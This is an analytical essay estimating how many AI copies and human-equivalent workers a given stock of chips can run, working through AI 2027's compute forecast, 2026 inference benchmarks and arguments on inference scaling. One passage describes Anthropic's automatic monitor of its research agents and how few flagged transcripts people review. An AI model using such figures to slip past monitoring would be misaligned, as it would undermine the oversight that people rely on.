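*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), contains the most explicit published calculation of how many copies a developer could run at different speeds. *Compute Forecast* assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters running on inference chips that the leading company designed for itself. Each chip is a large assembly with as much silicon as 60 H100s. It counts as 100 H100e and has 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The calculation uses 1,000 of these chips, or 100,000 H100e.

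To run as many copies as possible, Dean puts one instance of the model on each chip. At half a byte per weight, the model fills 5 terabytes. He reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for stored context, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. To generate one token for each copy, the chip reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 of context. At 720 terabytes per second it can do this 45 times a second, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each.

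To run copies as fast as possible, he spreads each instance over ten chips and gives it only ten copies. The stored context shrinks to about 0.3 terabytes, so generating each token requires reading 5.3 terabytes at 7,200 terabytes per second. Each copy can then generate 1,350 tokens per second, but only 1,000 copies can run at once.

The fast copies run 30 times as fast, but there are 1/440 as many of them. Total output therefore falls about fifteenfold, from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Most of the loss occurs because each read of the 5 terabytes of weights serves ten copies instead of 440.

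In Dean's estimate, each copy's stored context takes up 25 gigabytes. A plain design with his dimensions (250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide) would need about 250 gigabytes at the same precision, so he must be assuming tenfold compression. That is reasonable, since many current models compress their context heavily.

The second, Dean's assumption that communication between the ten chips causes no bottleneck, matters more. If each layer needs three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds, as in the Nvidia study, the 250 layers add 1.1 milliseconds to a read that takes 0.7 milliseconds, and the top speed drops from 1,350 to about 540 tokens per second. The same delay would barely affect the slow copies, which already take 22 milliseconds per token. The fast copies would then be about 13 times as fast as the slow ones, but running them would cut throughput by a factor of 35.

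For the scenario, Dean chose points between the extremes. The leading company spends 6% of its compute on running AI researchers. The last column of the table below multiplies his number of copies by their speed.

| Quarter of 2027 | Inference chips | Parameters | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
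| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

The first row follows from the stated inputs if each instance occupies four chips and serves 300 copies. The later rows depend on the scenario's claim that automated research will shrink the model to a fifth of its size while making it far more capable.

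Dean's summary gives a different result for the end of 2027, with about 1 million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, which he equates with 500 words per second. That is about 670 tokens per second for each copy, or 670 million tokens per second in total. This total is 2.6 times the table's, although both use the same 6% of compute, and Dean does not explain the difference. The table is safer to quote because readers can recalculate at least part of it.

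### The same exercise with a model of 2026

DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It takes up about 800 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports May 2026 tests of the model on Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output per request. The tests used different numbers of chips, so the second column below scales each result to a full rack of 72.

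| Tokens per second, each copy | Copies per 72 chips | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Hardware cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9,216 | 11,056 | $0.07 |
| 26 | 3,686 | 6,812 | $0.11 |
| 37 | 494 | 1,920 | $0.38 |
| 73 | 18 | 139 | $5.31 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, speed rises 5.6-fold, throughput falls 80-fold and the number of copies falls 512-fold. This trade-off is much worse than Dean's, but most of the loss of throughput comes toward the bottom of the table. Doubling the speed from 13 to 26 tokens per second lowers throughput by only 38%. SemiAnalysis warns that it tested few configurations at the fast end, so the last row may reflect poor tuning as much as a physical limit.

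At the slow end, Dean's method gives roughly the right answer. Eight of the chips in that test generated the output, and together they have 2.3 terabytes of memory and 64 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Reading everything in memory for each token would take 36 milliseconds, or 28 tokens per second. The measured speed was 13 tokens per second, about half of that. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the top row is about 50 copies per H100e. This is close to the earlier FLOP-based rate of 74 copies at 10 tokens per second, although that rate was for a model with twice as many active parameters.

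DeepSeek V4 Pro's design makes small batches especially wasteful. In each layer, the model sends each token through 6 of 384 blocks of weights, called experts, plus one that every token uses. The chips must store all the experts but read only those that the batch uses. If each token's experts were picked at random, a batch of 64 would use about 63% of them and a batch of 300 about 99%. The chips would therefore read only 1.6 times as many experts to serve almost five times as many copies.

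A lone copy would read only about 25 gigabytes per token, not counting context. Four GB300s could do that 1,300 times a second, but the fastest speeds SemiAnalysis has measured for the model are far lower. Software overheads and delays between chips probably account for most of the gap, as Erdil's analysis would suggest.

Software changes can make a conversion between copies and speed badly out of date within weeks, even when the model and hardware stay the same. PyTorch, the open-source project behind much AI software, reports that throughput at about 50 tokens per second per user rose from about 2,200 tokens per second per chip in April 2026 to 11,200 in June, with the same type of chip and the same request lengths. The June software used a form of speculative decoding, drafting several tokens at a time, which the April version did not. A chip's throughput at 50 tokens per second per user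 in June matched its throughput at 13 in the May tests, which used a different serving program.

### What speed costs in 2026

More recent tests from SemiAnalysis, in a copy from October 2026, replay real coding sessions on an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The systems reached between 53 and 285 tokens per second per user. On the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, throughput fell from 30,098 tokens per second per chip at 111 tokens per second per user to 4,252 at 227, so doubling the speed raised the hardware cost per token about sevenfold. These totals are high compared with the May figures because most of the input comes from stored context, which the chips do not have to process again.

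On another page for the GB200, SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.008 per million tokens at 100 tokens per second and $0.17 at 200, or 21 times as much. The two estimates, 7 times and 21 times, differ so much because the result depends on the exact starting speed and the configurations tested. Both cover the cost of owning and running the hardware, but not the margins providers add.

Erdil found that the prices and speeds providers offered in 2024 fitted his model if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of the speed at which it was generated. In that case, raising speed by 10% from the levels providers had chosen would have raised the cost per token by about a third.

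Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, bases its speed targets on services already on sale. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) lists targets of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The highest planned target for gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, is 2,000 tokens per second.

Some companies build chips specifically for speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* names Nvidia's Groq line, Cerebras and SambaNova. The Cerebras WSE-3 is a whole silicon wafer with its memory on the processor. Dean gives its bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes per second, almost 6,000 times that of an H100, but it holds only 44 gigabytes and costs $2 million to $3 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights alone would fill 19 of them, costing roughly $40 million to $60 million. Davies and colleagues calculate that for a small model with short contexts, designs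 of this type are nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary chips when users accept low speeds. They suit an owner who needs a few very fast copies, but are a poor way to run a large workforce.

### From tokens to finished work

A copy that writes nine times as fast does not finish its work nine times as soon. For an agent, the time to complete a task is approximately

time = turns × (wait for first token + tokens per turn ÷ speed + time for tools) + waits for people

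A turn is one round in which the agent reads the latest results, writes something and perhaps calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program's test suite. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens per request and a median output of only about 150 tokens.

Suppose a task takes 200 turns of 150 tokens each, and each turn includes a one-second wait for the first token and five seconds for tools. The task takes 45 minutes at 20 tokens per second and 23 minutes at 180, so a ninefold increase in writing speed only about halves the time. Even with instantaneous writing, it would take 20 minutes. These waits are invented, but waiting limits the speedup in this way whenever agents write little between tool calls. The effect is weaker when they reason at length. About one output in twenty in the Artificial Analysis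 sessions runs to 2,000 tokens or more, and with the same waits, a 2,000-token turn is about six times as fast at 180 tokens per second as at 20.

Published speeds leave out the wait for the first token. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* defines output speed as tokens per second after the first token arrives, and measures the wait separately. Its lowest speed target for DeepSeek V4 Pro requires 95% of requests to receive their first token within 10 seconds, and its highest target requires this within 3 seconds. SemiAnalysis compared two systems running the model and found that they differed much more in this wait than in token rate. An agent that writes 150 tokens at a time can easily spend longer waiting than writing.

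Models also differ in how many tokens they write to get the same result. Dean assumed that OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 wrote eight tokens of private reasoning for each token of answer. At that ratio, a copy running at 180 tokens per second produces 20 answer tokens per second. A model that needs half as many tokens for the same task can run at half the speed and finish writing at the same time.

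When an agent has to wait for a person's approval or the result of a day-long experiment, faster writing saves almost none of that time. Dean's forecast allows for this. In it, the leading company in late 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for the experiments they design. Dean keeps the first figure low because more researchers would leave too little compute for experiments.

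## What counts as one human worker

Analysts need a unit of labour to estimate how much human work a stock of chips can do, because the number of copies the chips can run and the speed of each copy are not enough to determine it. Epoch AI uses the "human-equivalent digital worker", the amount of AI output that equals one person's output in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. Like horsepower, the unit measures a quantity of work and need not correspond to a single machine. Ten copies that each do a tenth of a person's daily work make up one worker, and a single very fast copy may make up several.

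Counting AI workers requires deciding how much computation equals one person's day. One common method counts the words that pass through a person's head, measured in tokens. Another counts the tokens an AI uses on a job that takes a person a known number of hours. A third uses the computing power of the brain, and a fourth compares the cost of running the AI with a wage. For the same chips, the highest count of workers is about 700 times the lowest.

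### Four yardsticks

Most of the early counts of copies, including Davidson's and Aschenbrenner's, relied on words. At three-quarters of a word per token, the common choices come to these totals for an eight-hour day:

| What the yardstick counts | Rate | Tokens in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 words per minute | 33,000 |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 100 tokens per minute | 48,000 |
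| Reading | 238 words per minute | 152,000 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 380 words per minute | 243,000 |
| Writing, speech and thought together (Davidson) | 10 tokens per second | 288,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of nine, which is small for this subject. A more serious weakness is that a token of human thought and a token of model output may not accomplish the same amount of work. In Epoch AI's example of translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but on many programming tasks it needs more.

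The second yardstick measures that exchange rate directly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. If a model uses 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, eight hours of such work takes 4 million tokens. This is the best grounded of the four yardsticks for current models, but it covers only software tasks that the model can finish. The exchange rate can also change with every new model.

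The brain yardstick compares the chips' computing speed with the brain's. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could probably match the brain's performance with suitable software, though he thought that software might be very hard to write. Dividing the chips' speed by 10^15 gives a number of brains. The result depends on how a brain-like program might work and only a little on how today's language models work.

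The wage yardstick compares the cost of having a human do a task with the cost of having an AI do it. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10. Converting this comparison into a number of workers also requires the hourly price of a chip. Dividing the AI's cost by that price gives the amount of chip time that replaces the hour of human labour.

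### From OpenAI's chips to 7 million workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI applied the two token yardsticks to OpenAI. It estimated that the company had about 1.1 million H100e and used 44% of them, about 480,000, to run models for users. At their full 8-bit speed those chips could do about 8×10^25 FLOP a day. Chips achieve much less than this when running models, so Epoch assumed 5% to 30% of the peak and used a round figure of 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The chips could therefore process between 17 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

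Epoch also made an estimate from the number of messages. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's growth rate they would have been sending about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for companies that use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

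Epoch AI found it reassuring that Google reported about 35 trillion tokens a day. That is a loose check, because in a May 2026 article Epoch AI judged that a later Google total very likely includes the tokens its models read as well as those they write. If the 35 trillion does too, only about 4 trillion would be output at the article's assumed ratio for Google of eight tokens read for each one written.

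The rest is division. A person who thinks 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

On METR's tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million AI workers. Epoch combined the two measures into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and called the whole calculation speculative.

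The median is close to the middle of the METR-based range and less than a tenth of the word-based figure. The central estimate of 7 million therefore depends most on the task yardstick, and someone who distrusts that yardstick should put little weight on the estimate.

### Workers per H100-equivalent

Dividing the workers by the chips gives a conversion rate that applies to any stock:

7 million ÷ 480,000 H100e ≈ 15 workers per H100e

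Epoch's interval corresponds to between 0.8 and 625 workers per H100e. At the central rate, 200,000 H100e, or 1% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, would run 3 million workers, with an interval of about 170,000 to 125 million. These figures are for chips that only run models. If the workers are spread over all 1.1 million H100e that OpenAI then had, including those it used for research and training, the rate falls to about 6 per H100e.

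The number of tokens needed to replace a day of a person's work is much more uncertain than the speed of the hardware. Epoch's inputs imply about 460 tokens per second for each H100e, while the earlier rate of 74 copies at 10 tokens per second implies 740.

The brain yardstick gives a far lower count for the same chips. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours does 8.6×10^19 FLOP, and 10^25 divided by that is 116,000, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. Epoch mistakenly describes this result as "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate of 7 million, which is only 60 to 70 times as large. Part of that gap arises because the brain count assumes a 24-hour day, while the token counts assume eight hours. Counting only eight hours of brain time per worker raises the brain count to about 350,000 and shrinks the gap to a factor of 20.

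The brain-based figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per worker is probably too high for work that GPT-5 can already do. With that much computing power, GPT-5 could process between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens per second, while METR's tasks needed the equivalent of 28 to 280 tokens per second over a working day. The brain-based figure may suit a future system that needs much more computation to do what current models cannot, but it is little help in estimating the labour available from an existing model.

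*Compute as People*, an essay by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses costs to estimate how much computing replaces an hour of human work. In METR's study, about $80 of model use at public prices replaced roughly 13 hours of human labour, or $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that, so half an hour on an H100 was equivalent to an hour of expert work. The essay put the world's stock at 4 million H100e at the end of 2024, counting only Nvidia's chips, which gives 8 million hours of human work every hour. It compares this with about a billion knowledge workers and concludes that even an AI able to do every office task could have added only about 1% to their number.

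The essay counts hours of work done per hour, so each of its 8 million workers works 24 hours a day. The same chips would do the work of 24 million people working eight-hour days, or 6 people per H100e, which is within a factor of three of Epoch's rate. The two estimates are this close partly because both use METR's data.

The prices also add uncertainty in both directions. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour, $6 would pay for two hours of chip time, and the count would fall to a quarter. But public prices include the developer's profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models. If so, the work used half as much computing as the full price would buy.

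The table puts all the yardsticks on the same 480,000 H100e.

| Yardstick | One worker's day | Workers | Workers per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million | 165 |
| METR's timed tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million | 5–50 |
| Epoch AI's combined median | | 7 million | 15 |
| Cost (caseymilkweed) | 4 hours on an H100 | 2.9 million | 6 |
| Brain, 8 hours | 10^15 FLOP/s | 350,000 | 0.7 |
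| Brain, 24 hours | 10^15 FLOP/s | 116,000 | 0.24 |

### Bringing the rate up to 2026

OpenAI has more chips now, and by Epoch AI's figures, about 870,000 H100e served its users at the end of 2025. At 15 workers per H100e, they would do the work of 13 million people, and Epoch's interval would run from 0.7 million to more than 500 million.

The rate itself can also be tested on newer hardware, with Epoch AI's calculation for the world's GB200 and GB300 chips (about 8.6 million H100e) running Kimi K2.6, a model that Epoch rates about as capable as GPT-5. If Kimi also needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day of human work, the chips would do this much:

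| Input per request | Tokens written per second, all chips | Workers per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 25–250 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 7.5–75 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.6–6 |

The middle row is the most relevant because coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input per request, and its range includes Epoch's figure of 15. Agents deep in long tasks are closer to the bottom row, where a chip does the work of a few people at most. The calculation gives only a rough estimate of the rate, since Kimi and GPT-5 may well differ in how much they write to finish the same job.

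The number of workers also depends on whether the tokens counted are those a model reads or those it writes. The essay *Compute as People* quotes a study of RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks, in which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 500,000 in each eight-hour run. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day by the tokens written per run gives 38 million runs a day, while dividing by all the tokens gives only about 640,000. The actual number lies in between, since reading takes much less computation per token than writing, especially when the chips can reuse stored context. The study also shows that comparisons based on time are limited, because an agent that runs for eight hours has not necessarily done what a person would do in eight hours.

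### Machines that work all day

Epoch AI divides the tokens that chips produce in 24 hours by the tokens a person gets through in eight. Its 7 million workers are therefore equivalent to about 2.3 million working at any moment. Hospitals similarly employ three or more nurses to keep one post staffed around the clock. Over a whole week, filling one post continuously takes 4.2 full-time employees rather than three, because each works about 40 of the 168 hours.

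The daily count is better for estimating the total work done in a month. The smaller number is better for estimating how many problems the AI can work on at once, or how much it can do in the next hour. Both assume that the chips stay busy at night, but agents that wait for instructions from office workers will often leave them idle.

An agent that works human hours is easy to confuse with one that runs all the time. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week, and counts 6.8 million of them worldwide in early 2026. But its calculation gives each agent enough hardware to run all the time. If the agents took turns on the same chips, the count would be about 28 million. The site gives no source for most of its other inputs, including the throughput of each machine, so neither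 figure deserves much confidence.

A worker in this sense may also be slower than a person. Epoch's estimate implies that each of the 2.3 million simultaneous workers uses about 94 tokens per second, but commercial services commonly generate 30 to 60 per second for one user, so one worker would require two or three copies running at once. If a task can't be split between copies, a single copy generating 50 tokens per second needs more than five hours to produce the million tokens that GPT-5 sometimes used on a task that takes a person an hour. The chips would still complete as many tasks per day as Epoch calculated.

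### Failures and supervision

All these rates cover only what Epoch AI calls "the tasks that AIs are able to perform", and people can do many things that current models cannot do with any amount of computing. The costs used in *Compute as People* also leave out failed runs, which anyone using agents for real work has to pay for, because METR's figures describe successful runs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents used by the company's research staff completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The agents succeeded 79% of the time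 at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, and every retry had the same chance of success, a 46% success rate would cut 15 workers per H100e to about 7, and a 35% rate to about 5. Real failures are probably less random. An agent that cannot do a task may fail ten times in a row, and all the computing used on those attempts would then produce nothing.

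Someone also has to notice the failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI frequently need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. When people do the checking, their time limits the number of AI workers, however many chips there are:

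workers per supervisor = s × h ÷ v

where s is the success rate, h is the number of hours a person would need for the task, and v is the number of hours a person spends checking each attempt. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate and 20 minutes of checking, one supervisor can oversee the work of about four people. With an hour of checking per attempt, the figure drops to 1.4. The checking times are invented, but they show the scale of the problem. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier developers at around 10,000. At four workers each, these people could supervise some 40,000 AI workers, a tiny fraction of the 7 million that OpenAI's chips alone might support.

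Customers can supervise agents too, and checking the work takes little time or computing power for many tasks. A program's test suite runs in seconds, and a second model can review the first one's work with some more chip time. Anthropic already does most of its safety monitoring this way. An automatic monitor checks every action by its research agents, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 during August 2026. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but people see only about 50 of them. However, the monitor checks for dangerous behaviour, not the quality of the work. The Decoder reports that human review of code quality had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

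The same limit applies to any job that AI can do only in part. If AI takes over a fraction f of the hours and a person still has to do the rest, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − f), however many AI workers help. If AI takes over 80% of the hours, for example, output can rise at most fivefold. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. So a million AI workers who can each do four-fifths of a job add much less than 800,000 workers who can do all of it, unless enough people are available to do the remaining fifth.

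### Agents at work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic published counts of its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

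This is far below what Anthropic's hardware could support. Based on the May 2026 tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, 30,000 copies running at 37 tokens per second would need about 11,000 H100e, less than 1% of the 1.19 million that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Anthropic's own models may need much more computing power, but even at ten times as much, the agents would take up less than a tenth of that stock. The company needs the rest for customers, training and experiments, so the count mostly reflects how much work its staff chose to give to agents on that platform.

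A count of 30,000 agents also doesn't mean that Anthropic had gained 30,000 employees, because an agent is a running program with a task, and it counts as one agent whether it is writing code, waiting for an experiment to finish or repeating another agent's work. Raj reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

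Many agents may also share one job. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Splitting a task this way gets more done in a given time, at least up to a point, but the result is one proof. Finding it in the same few days might have taken far fewer people, or might have been impossible for a human team of any size.

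OpenAI measures running time instead of counting agents. Infobae reports that one "agent-workday" is eight hours of continuous running, and that by October 2026 researchers were using 5.7 of them per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

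An agent-workday is as long as a human working day, but it measures only how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that an earlier OpenAI figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher is 24.8 hours of running time added up over several agents, and that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in research output.

A survey gives some idea of what the running time was worth. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By that answer, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so each researcher's agents add two-thirds of a person. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, eight or nine agent-workdays match one day of human work. If the same rate held at Anthropic, its 30,000 agents, running day and night, would do the work of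 about 10,000 people.

Answers to the other question suggest a higher value. 27 of 28 researchers chose the latest internal model over the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Both questions are hypothetical, and people who use a tool every day may misjudge how much it helps them. Still, both sets of answers suggest that a researcher's agents were worth about one colleague or more, at a time when most researchers had four or more running at once.

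By October, the agents were no longer cheap. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's public prices, up from more than $600 in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). METR's study valued a software engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, or about $1,150 for eight hours, so $2,400 would have paid for about two engineers for a day. OpenAI's own costs are lower, but at public prices, if the typical researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays for that money, an hour of agent time cost about $53. That is roughly nine times what *Compute as People* allowed for an hour of finished human work.

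## Harder thinking and the number of workers

A given stock of chips produces a roughly fixed number of tokens a day, but the number of tokens needed to replace an hour of human work depends on how hard the work is. Models often do better on hard problems when they write more before answering. This is called inference scaling, because the extra computation happens while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Chips that could do the routine work of millions of people might therefore do the work of only a few thousand top experts.

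### What extra tokens buy

A model can use extra tokens to reason at length, checking its steps and dropping bad ideas, or to write several solutions and keep one that passes a test. In a small programming example from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent given the raw text of one bug report fixed the bug 47% of the time at a low thinking setting and 99% at a high one. On most of the study's five tasks the setting made little difference, because the agent nearly always succeeded anyway. Clearer instructions helped too. With ten descriptions of the same bug that were more structured, the agent succeeded 99.6% of the time.

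For that bug report, high effort saves compute only if it uses less than about 2.1 times as much per attempt as low effort. Otherwise, running the agent at low effort and trying again after each failure uses less compute, provided that failures are random and a test catches them.

The number of workers depends on tokens per hour of human work, not tokens per task. Epoch AI's central rate of 15 workers per H100e implies about 2.6 million tokens for a day of human work. If harder jobs take 100 times as many tokens per day of work, the chips that Epoch AI estimates could do the work of 7 million people would do the work of only 70,000. But if a job takes ten times as many tokens and would also take a person ten times as long, the number of workers does not change.

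### Greenblatt's 20,000 experts

Around the end of 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, used inference scaling to question the early estimates of hundreds of millions of copies. He supposed that the first AI systems to match top human experts would do so only by thinking at great length, in which case they might cost ten times as much as the experts they replaced.

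His budget was $15 million of compute an hour. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute that year, or $570,000 an hour, and he assumed that spending would triple each year for three years. He valued an expert's time at $300 an hour and assumed that an AI running day and night works four hours for every hour a person works:

$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 expert equivalents

The budget would pay for 50,000 experts at a time. At ten times the price per worker, it would pay for 5,000 AIs, which would do the work of 20,000 people.

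If an H100e costs $3 an hour, $15 million rents 5 million of them for an hour. At the earlier rate of 74 copies per H100e, those chips could run 370 million copies at 10 tokens per second. At Epoch AI's rate, they could do the work of 75 million people on tasks within GPT-5's reach. Greenblatt's estimate for the same chips is much lower, mainly because he assumed far more computation for each hour of work.

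Compute spending so far has been close to Greenblatt's budget. His growth rate would have put OpenAI at about $5.1 million an hour in 2026, and Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic in the third quarter of that year is about $4.5 million an hour. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass $15 million an hour around the middle of 2027, about when Greenblatt expected.

The tenfold cost is much less certain, since Greenblatt picked it to illustrate his point. Redwood Research has since estimated that, at the task length where frontier models succeed half the time, they complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Using 3% instead of tenfold in Greenblatt's formula gives 6.7 million workers. If the 3% covers only a single attempt, each success would cost twice as much because half the attempts fail, and the number of workers would halve.

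However, the two cost figures describe different kinds of AI worker. Redwood's applies to tasks that current models can often finish, while Greenblatt was describing an AI that can do everything a top expert does. No such AI seems to exist yet, so nobody can measure what it would cost to run. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

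Greenblatt expected the shortage to be brief. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini roughly a year and a half after GPT-4. The newer model was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper, so the cost fell about 20-fold a year. He admitted that he had chosen a striking case, but thought that AI systems working on AI research might make costs fall faster. If costs fell 50-fold a year, 20,000 expert equivalents would become a million in one year. When a reader asked how long the expensive phase would last, he said three months or less was plausible.

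He still thought even a short phase would matter. Once expert-level AIs become cheap to run, the budget that used to run only a few of them might run a few systems well beyond human ability. He also noted that an owner might get more from the chips by running weaker AIs on more tasks, in which case few expert-level systems would run even after they became possible.

### Finnveden's mediocre AIs

Lukas Finnveden's essay on mediocre and specialised AIs predates reasoning models. It assumes that developers improve a model by making it larger and training it on more text, so a developer that can train a very capable model always has enough chips to run a great many copies.

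If each of the 20 million tokens per second in his estimate were worth as much as a second of a researcher's thought, the AI would be doing far more research than all human AI researchers combined. So AI would overtake human researchers while each token was still worth less than a second of human thought. The first AI systems to matter in research would be numerous and individually mediocre, or good at only a few things. They would make up for this by reasoning for a long time, dividing up tasks and trying many solutions.

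This works only if more workers can make up for lower ability. Finnveden said that if they cannot, people would keep doing most AI research until the models suddenly became good enough, and would then fall far behind the models.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. In a later exchange about reasoning models, Finnveden said he would still call some inference scaling "lots of mediocre thinking", even if a user saw only one very clever AI. Suppose 20 million tokens per second supply 400,000 streams of 50 tokens per second, and matching one expert takes 100 streams. Finnveden's method then gives 400,000 mediocre AIs, and Greenblatt's gives 4,000 experts running at once.

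Finnveden and Greenblatt disagree about how models become capable. In Finnveden's account, capable models come from large training runs, so plenty of chips are available to run them. In Greenblatt's, a developer reaches the same level sooner, with a smaller training run and more thinking per task, so it has fewer chips and each worker needs more computing power. Both accounts could be right, but about different years.

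### Fewer copies and costlier experts

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for this trade. It concerns pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The 0.7 figure lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 that earlier research found, and it varies between tasks.

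Suppose one developer improves its model by using ten times as much compute for pre-training. If training takes no longer than before, this requires ten times as many chips, and the Chinchilla rule implies that the developer can afterwards run about 3.2 times as many copies. A second developer gets the same improvement from inference, which by Ord's rule takes about 27 times as much compute per task. With no new chips, it can do only a twenty-seventh as many tasks. At the same level of ability, the first developer can therefore do about 85 times as much work as the second. If the 0.7 in Ord's rule were 1, inference would need only ten times as much compute per task and the ratio would be about 32. If it were 0.5, inference would need a hundred times as much and the ratio would be about 320.

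Ord draws the same conclusion for a hundredfold increase in inference. A new model could at first handle only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that needed no extra thinking. He adds that this can also be seen as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly, since the total work per day is the same. Each further tenfold increase in inference could also make the first human-level systems up to ten times more expensive. For a while they might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers time to study them and governments time to see them demonstrated before they changed the economy.

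Ord (2025) repeats these arguments in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. The report revises the earlier paper, so it is not independent support. It assumes that pre-training stalls at about the level of GPT-5, whereas the paper assumed GPT-4. It also emphasises that extra inference often stops helping after a few orders of magnitude.

An owner can reserve long thinking for certain jobs. Ord says it helps most on problems with checkable answers and problems that people solve slowly and methodically, so a hard mathematics problem might get 1,000 times as much compute as a simple question. The owner could then run many workers on easy tasks but very few on hard ones. A larger model, by contrast, uses more compute on every token, whether the task is easy or hard.

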